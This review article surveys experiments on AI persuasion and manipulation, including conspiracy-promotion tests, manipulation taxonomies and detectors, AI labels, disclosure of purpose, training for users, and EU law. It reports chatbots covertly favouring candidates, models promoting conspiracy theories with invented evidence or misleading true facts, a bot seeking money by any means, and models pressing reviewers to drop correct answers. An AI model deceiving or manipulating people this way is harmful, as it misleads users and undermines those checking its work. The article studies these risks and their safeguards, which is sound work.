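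Even a very small effect could decide a close election. Suppose that 5 million people vote, that 20% of them use a chatbot that covertly favours one candidate, and that one in 100 of those users switches to that candidate from the only rival. The 10,000 switched votes would change the margin by 20,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points. This example probably overstates the effect. The 1-point effect in the covert experiment was statistically indistinguishable from zero. That chatbot also argued against each participant's existing view, whereas a chatbot promoting one candidate could not gain votes from users who already supported that candidate. Velez and colleagues also expect smaller effects in a prominent election than on basic income.

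## Which dangers follow, and which safeguards have been tested?

Language models can make people believe false things about as effectively as they can correct false beliefs. This danger has the best experimental support of those researchers worry about. Telling the model to be accurate greatly reduced the harm in one experiment, but anyone who wants to mislead people can leave that instruction out. Labelling chatbots as AI has done little to reduce persuasion.

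The evidence for the other dangers is weaker. A chatbot might exploit people's weaknesses, such as loneliness or fear. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, a chatbot tried by any means to get money from people, without naming a cause, and 32.4% of those with no special training agreed to pay. But the money was imaginary, and the experiment didn't test whether people agreed because the chatbot exploited their weaknesses. In the Google DeepMind study of harmful manipulation, using more manipulative cues did not consistently have a greater effect on people.

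A company or government that controls a popular chatbot could also push one view on millions of people. Most leading models follow instructions to mislead, as the conspiracy experiments below show. However, the eight-week test of covert persuasion barely changed anyone's views, and nobody has tested such a campaign on a whole population.

An AI system could also sway the people checking its work. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, chatbots talked many people out of correct answers about physics and logic, though those people were not professional reviewers. MIT Sloan describes consultants at Boston Consulting Group who tried to check a model's advice on a business case. The harder they challenged the model, the harder it defended its original answer. This behaviour is worrying, but it doesn't show how often the consultants gave in. The article recommends checking a model's answers outside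 the chat.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

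Unsure people can move in either direction, which makes the comparison fair, but the results don't show whether a chatbot could persuade a firm sceptic. The experiments also had no control group without persuasion, because similar earlier studies had found almost no change in people who discussed something unrelated.

The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. In the first, the researchers had removed nearly all of the model's safeguards by further training. In the second, they used the standard model, and in the third, they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

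| Version of GPT-4o | Change when arguing for (points) | Change when arguing against (points) | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

The standard safeguards made almost no difference. When told to argue for the conspiracy theory, the standard model did so in 97% of conversations, the same share as the model without safeguards.

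In the first experiment, large shifts in belief were more common when people heard the case for the truth, which the averages don't show. Of the people who heard arguments against their theory, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Arguments for the theory made many people slightly more inclined to believe it, while a smaller number gave it up almost entirely after hearing the arguments against it.

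Participants did not seem to notice that they were getting worse information. In the first experiment, they rated the model's arguments at 4.11 out of 5 when it promoted the theory and 3.84 when it opposed it, and they also found the promoting model more informative and less adversarial. (A later analysis that pools all four experiments has the ratings favouring the model that opposed the theory, which contradicts the paper's own summary.)

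### Why the accuracy instruction worked

The instruction to be accurate cut the effect of the model arguing for the theory by about 60% and left the effect of the model arguing against it almost unchanged. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory as instructed, often because it set out accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations.

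In the remaining 85%, the model did promote the theory, but with only 64% of the standard model's effect. Costello and colleagues mainly credit the failures to comply. Their figures suggest a more even split:

- With the standard model, belief rose by 11.9 points.
- If the accurate model had always complied, belief would have risen by about 0.64 × 11.9 = 7.6 points.
- In fact it rose by 4.6 points.

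So weaker persuasion accounts for about 4.3 points of the drop, and the failures to comply account for about 3.0.

The accurate model could still mislead people without lying, by picking out suspicious-looking facts, leaving out the context, or placing true statements side by side so that they implied something false. Philosophers and psychologists call this paltering. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the standard model raised belief by 11.5 points. A fact-checker who tests one claim at a time would find few errors in such a conversation.

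This fits the earlier British result that inaccurate claims added almost nothing to persuasion. If a model can mislead people with true claims, removing its false claims will reduce the harm but not eliminate it.

### Corrections and refusals

After the conversations that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and its false claims were rebutted in a second conversation. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant's belief that the government controls behaviour with chemicals sprayed from aircraft rose from 49 to 99 after the conversation with GPT-4o, then fell to 10 after the correction.

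The conditions for this correction were unusually favourable, however. It came straight after the deception, addressed the exact claims the person had heard, and included an admission that the model had misled them. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would probably get none of this. The result shows that the new beliefs could be corrected, but not that they would fade on their own or that ordinary fact-checking would change them.

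The fourth experiment tested four newer models with their usual safeguards. This time, the researchers explicitly gave the models permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Promoted the theory when told to | False claims when told to promote | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
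| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

When told to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. People who talked to it therefore came to believe the theory less. A capable model can evidently resist this kind of instruction, but the other three companies' models did not. Claude raised belief the most, although its share of false claims was about half that of Grok and Gemini, which is further evidence that lying more doesn't make a model more persuasive.

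Participants in this experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory, before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. Arguments against the theory cut the proportion who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that proportion by at most 8.8 points, and no increase was statistically significant. People may be warier of repeating a doubtful claim in public than of believing it. But nobody published their post, so the difference could be smaller or larger on a real social network.

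### Where manipulation begins

A rule against promoting conspiracy theories is fairly clear, but a general rule against manipulation is harder to write because someone has to decide which kinds of persuasion it covers.

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) start with how people are persuaded. They distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people trustworthy evidence and sound reasons, from manipulation, which is likely to damage their ability to decide for themselves.

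El-Sayed and colleagues call that damage a process harm and distinguish it from an outcome harm, which is a bad result. If a chatbot gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily and they develop an eating disorder, the outcome is harmful but the process is not. If it uses made-up statistics to frighten someone into a sensible diet, the process is harmful even though the person benefits. They concentrate on process because outcomes depend so much on the individual. Advice to count calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight.

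They rank six mechanisms by how likely they are to cause process harm:

- **Higher risk:** deception, and manipulative strategies such as threats, scapegoating and fearmongering.
- **Intermediate risk:** seeming human, building trust and rapport, and altering how choices appear.
- **Lower risk:** personalisation, which can make either good or bad arguments more relevant.

El-Sayed and colleagues based their ranking on reasoning rather than measurement, and they say that it is not an exact science. They list cherry-picking under altering how choices appear, an intermediate risk. That placement looks doubtful after the conspiracy experiments, in which selective use of true facts was enough to raise belief in false theories.

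Their account also explains why an "emotion appeal" can be either legitimate or manipulative. Suppose a persuader for Save the Children does one of the following:

- describes a real child injured in a war, whose treatment the charity paid for
- tells the same story about a child who doesn't exist
- says that a child will die tonight if the persuadee refuses, and that it will be the persuadee's fault

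An annotator could label all three as emotion appeals. The real story stirs pity but also tells the persuadee what a donation can do, so the feeling is relevant to the decision. The invented story deceives the persuadee. The threat of blame greatly exaggerates what one small donation can change and uses guilt to rush the decision. An annotator would need to know whether the story was true and whether the feeling fitted the facts to tell these appeals apart, but the 2019 labels record neither.

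### Can a program spot manipulation?

In *SafePersuasion*, Kong, Rahman and colleagues (2025) tried to turn the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation into labels. Their taxonomy has four techniques of rational persuasion: empirical evidence, logical appeal, personal disclosure and persuasive inquiry. It has six techniques of manipulation: authority appeal, negative emotional appeal, othering (setting "us" against "them"), scarcity, social conformity and status quo bias.

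They applied it to 1,887 short comments from Change My View and labelled 1,165 as rational persuasion and 722 as manipulation. Language models had preselected likely examples of each, so the dataset doesn't show how common manipulation is on the forum. Of the manipulative comments, 418 were negative emotional appeals and only seven were authority appeals.

Two of the researchers labelled the comments. In the last two practice rounds, they agreed on whether a comment was manipulative 85% to 89% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.70. They then divided the remaining 1,700 comments between them, so only one person judged each.

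The taxonomy settles some hard cases by definition. A true warning that smoking causes lung cancer contains evidence and also stirs fear. It counts as rational if an annotator labels it empirical evidence, but as manipulation if they label it a negative emotional appeal. The researchers also left misinformation out of the taxonomy, so a false statistic could count as empirical evidence and therefore as rational. A program that learned these labels perfectly might still miss the false claims that caused concern in the conspiracy experiments.

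Kong and colleagues then asked three models to separate manipulation from rational persuasion. Accuracy ranged from 57.1% for a small Llama model to 74.9% for GPT-4.1. The worst results were below the 61.7% a model would get by always answering "rational persuasion". GPT-4.1 did best when the prompt included a few labelled examples. With those examples, it found 72.2% of the manipulative comments, and 65.7% of the comments it flagged were manipulative.

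A detector like this would raise many more false alarms in ordinary use. The published figures imply that GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged about 23% of the rational comments. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 messages are manipulative. The detector would catch about 36 of them but also flag about 220 of the other 950, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. Newer models may do better, but they would still have to classify the kinds of messages on which the two human annotators disagreed.

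### Labels that identify an AI

A simpler safeguard is to tell people that they are talking to a machine. When Shi and colleagues added "[bot]" to the name of their fundraising chatbot, "Jessie", the label had almost no effect on what people believed. 36.1% still thought they were talking to a human, compared with 34.3% without the label. Some said the replies had seemed heartfelt.

Among people who believed the name they were shown, the bot label was linked to fewer donations. The coefficient was −0.52, which would lower a 50% chance of donating to about 37%. But this comparison is not randomized, because it includes only the third of one group who believed "Jessie" was human and the two-thirds of the other group who accepted the bot label. As with the study's main finding, differences in trust could explain the result.

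Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested labels that people believed. In July 2024, they showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o about a policy, such as paying salaries to college athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. The message shifted support by an average of 9.74 points. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, with an uncertainty of less than two points either way.

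Earlier results conflict, partly because researchers measured different things. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label named an AI as the author. However, people can think less of an argument's source and still change their minds as much as others do.

### Arguing back

People may even be easier to persuade in conversation when they believe their partner is an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a human and others that it was an AI. A language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's view.

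People who thought they were talking to an AI expressed less disagreement, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They also changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with something whose opinion they can't change, so they don't rehearse the reasons for their own view.

Three variations support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and when they asked participants to persuade their partner. It disappeared when participants received a single message and couldn't reply, which may be why Gallegos and colleagues found no effect of labels on written messages. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people are more open to hearing an opposing policy position when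 they think it comes from an AI, although that doesn't mean they are convinced by it.

If Tomaino is right, labelling a chatbot that people had taken for a human could make it more persuasive about opinions, even if the label makes people less generous in a fundraising conversation. People still have good reasons to want to know what they are talking to, but a label may not reduce the chatbot's influence.

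### Revealing the purpose

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether it helps to tell people a chatbot's purpose. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The chatbot used the information prompt that had worked best in the 2025 British experiments. One group saw no notice, and another saw a prominent label about AI-generated content. A third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide that it was meant to persuade.

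| Notice | Attitude change (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label probably failed because people already knew that they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of participants in every group knew this, and nearly 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

Revealing the instructions cut persuasion in half. It also led participants to report arguing against the chatbot more in their minds. This fits Tomaino's account, though the researchers asked about it only after measuring attitudes. Participants also judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly and supported stronger penalties for it.

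The test may overstate what an ordinary disclosure would achieve. Participants learned that the chatbot had orders to conceal its aim, which sounds worse than a plain statement that a campaign wants their support. A dishonest campaign could also lie about its purpose. Even when participants could see its secret instructions, the chatbot still shifted their attitudes by 6.3 points.

Warnings may work less well when the chatbot tells people what they want to hear. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some saw a warning about this tendency, and others also saw a description of the harm it can do. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not its influence on them. Someone who learns that a political chatbot is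 designed to change their mind has a reason to resist it, but someone who is told they were right may not want to.

### Learning how a model works

*Train Yourself as an LLM* tested a lesson to prepare people for persuasive chatbots. About half of its 274 American participants spent roughly 15 minutes playing a language model in training. They predicted the next word in a text, imitated example answers, and chose between replies to earn a higher reward. Some exercises showed how models can use emotional appeals and personal information to persuade. The other participants watched a video about the history of AI.

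Everyone then met one of three chatbots, chosen at random:

- In the donation scenario, it asked for money for Save the Children.
- In the payment scenario, it tried to get money by any means and for no particular cause.
- In the hotel scenario, it helped people choose a hotel while favouring certain "featured" ones.

Across the three scenarios, the role-play reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%, which would lower a 50% chance to about 37%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from a 4% to a 65% reduction. The persuasion rate fell in each scenario, but each had only about 90 participants, too few to establish the effect in any single scenario.

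The training seems to have made people more resistant to persuasion in general, including to a legitimate request for charity. Some results suggest that they also became more discerning. Among those who agreed to pay, trained participants gave more than untrained ones in the donation scenario ($71.81 against $62.54) and less in the payment scenario ($43.18 against $60.82). These averages come from small groups spending imaginary money, so they are weak evidence. In the hotel scenario, trained participants rated the chatbot as more truthful and more persuasive, even though fewer of them chose the hotels it favoured.

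It is also unclear why the training worked. It raised people's knowledge of AI, but that knowledge did not predict who resisted persuasion. The exercises about persuasion may have produced the effect, or people may have been more alert after an interactive task than after a video. Costello and colleagues found that frequent users of AI were harder to persuade in either direction, which suggests that familiarity may help. People who trusted AI were easier to persuade. The role-play experiment measured persuasion immediately after the training, so we don't know how long the protection lasts.

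### From ethical conditions to law

Wang and colleagues set out ethical conditions for persuasive systems when they published PersuasionForGood in 2019:

- Developers should start from an intention that benefits the persuadees.
- Persuadees should know that they are talking to a machine and be able to contact the people behind it.
- Developers should explain why they collect personal information and analyse psychological traits, and should get active consent.
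- Developers should monitor conversations to keep the replies appropriate and free of discrimination.

Their task does not fit the first condition neatly, because the donations benefit children rather than the persuadees. More seriously, none of the conditions explicitly requires the system's claims to be true.

European law now covers part of the second condition. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests that this will do little to reduce persuasion. They point to a separate EU regulation as a better model. It requires political advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsors, but it doesn't cover chatbots.

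Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For the ban to apply, the technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic circumstances.

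The law therefore requires both a harmful process and a harmful outcome, whereas El-Sayed and colleagues regard manipulation as harmful in itself. A chatbot that tricks someone out of their savings would probably fall under the ban, but one that uses guilt to get someone to give 50 pence to charity almost certainly would not. A chatbot that makes someone believe a conspiracy theory is a harder case, because the changed belief may not lead to any decision, let alone a harmful one.

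AI companies have treated persuasion differently in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and how they will respond. OpenAI included persuasion as one of four tracked risk categories in its first framework, published in December 2023. It removed the category in April 2025, leaving persuasion to its rules on model behaviour and political campaigning and to its investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The threshold applies to models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations, resulting in severe harm. Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models in its October 2024 policy but made no specific commitments because it considered the ability not yet well enough understood.

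These positions don't predict how the companies' models behaved in the conspiracy experiments. GPT-5.2 was the only model that mostly refused to mislead people, even though its company had dropped persuasion from its framework. Gemini 3 Pro usually complied, although its company had added manipulation to its own.
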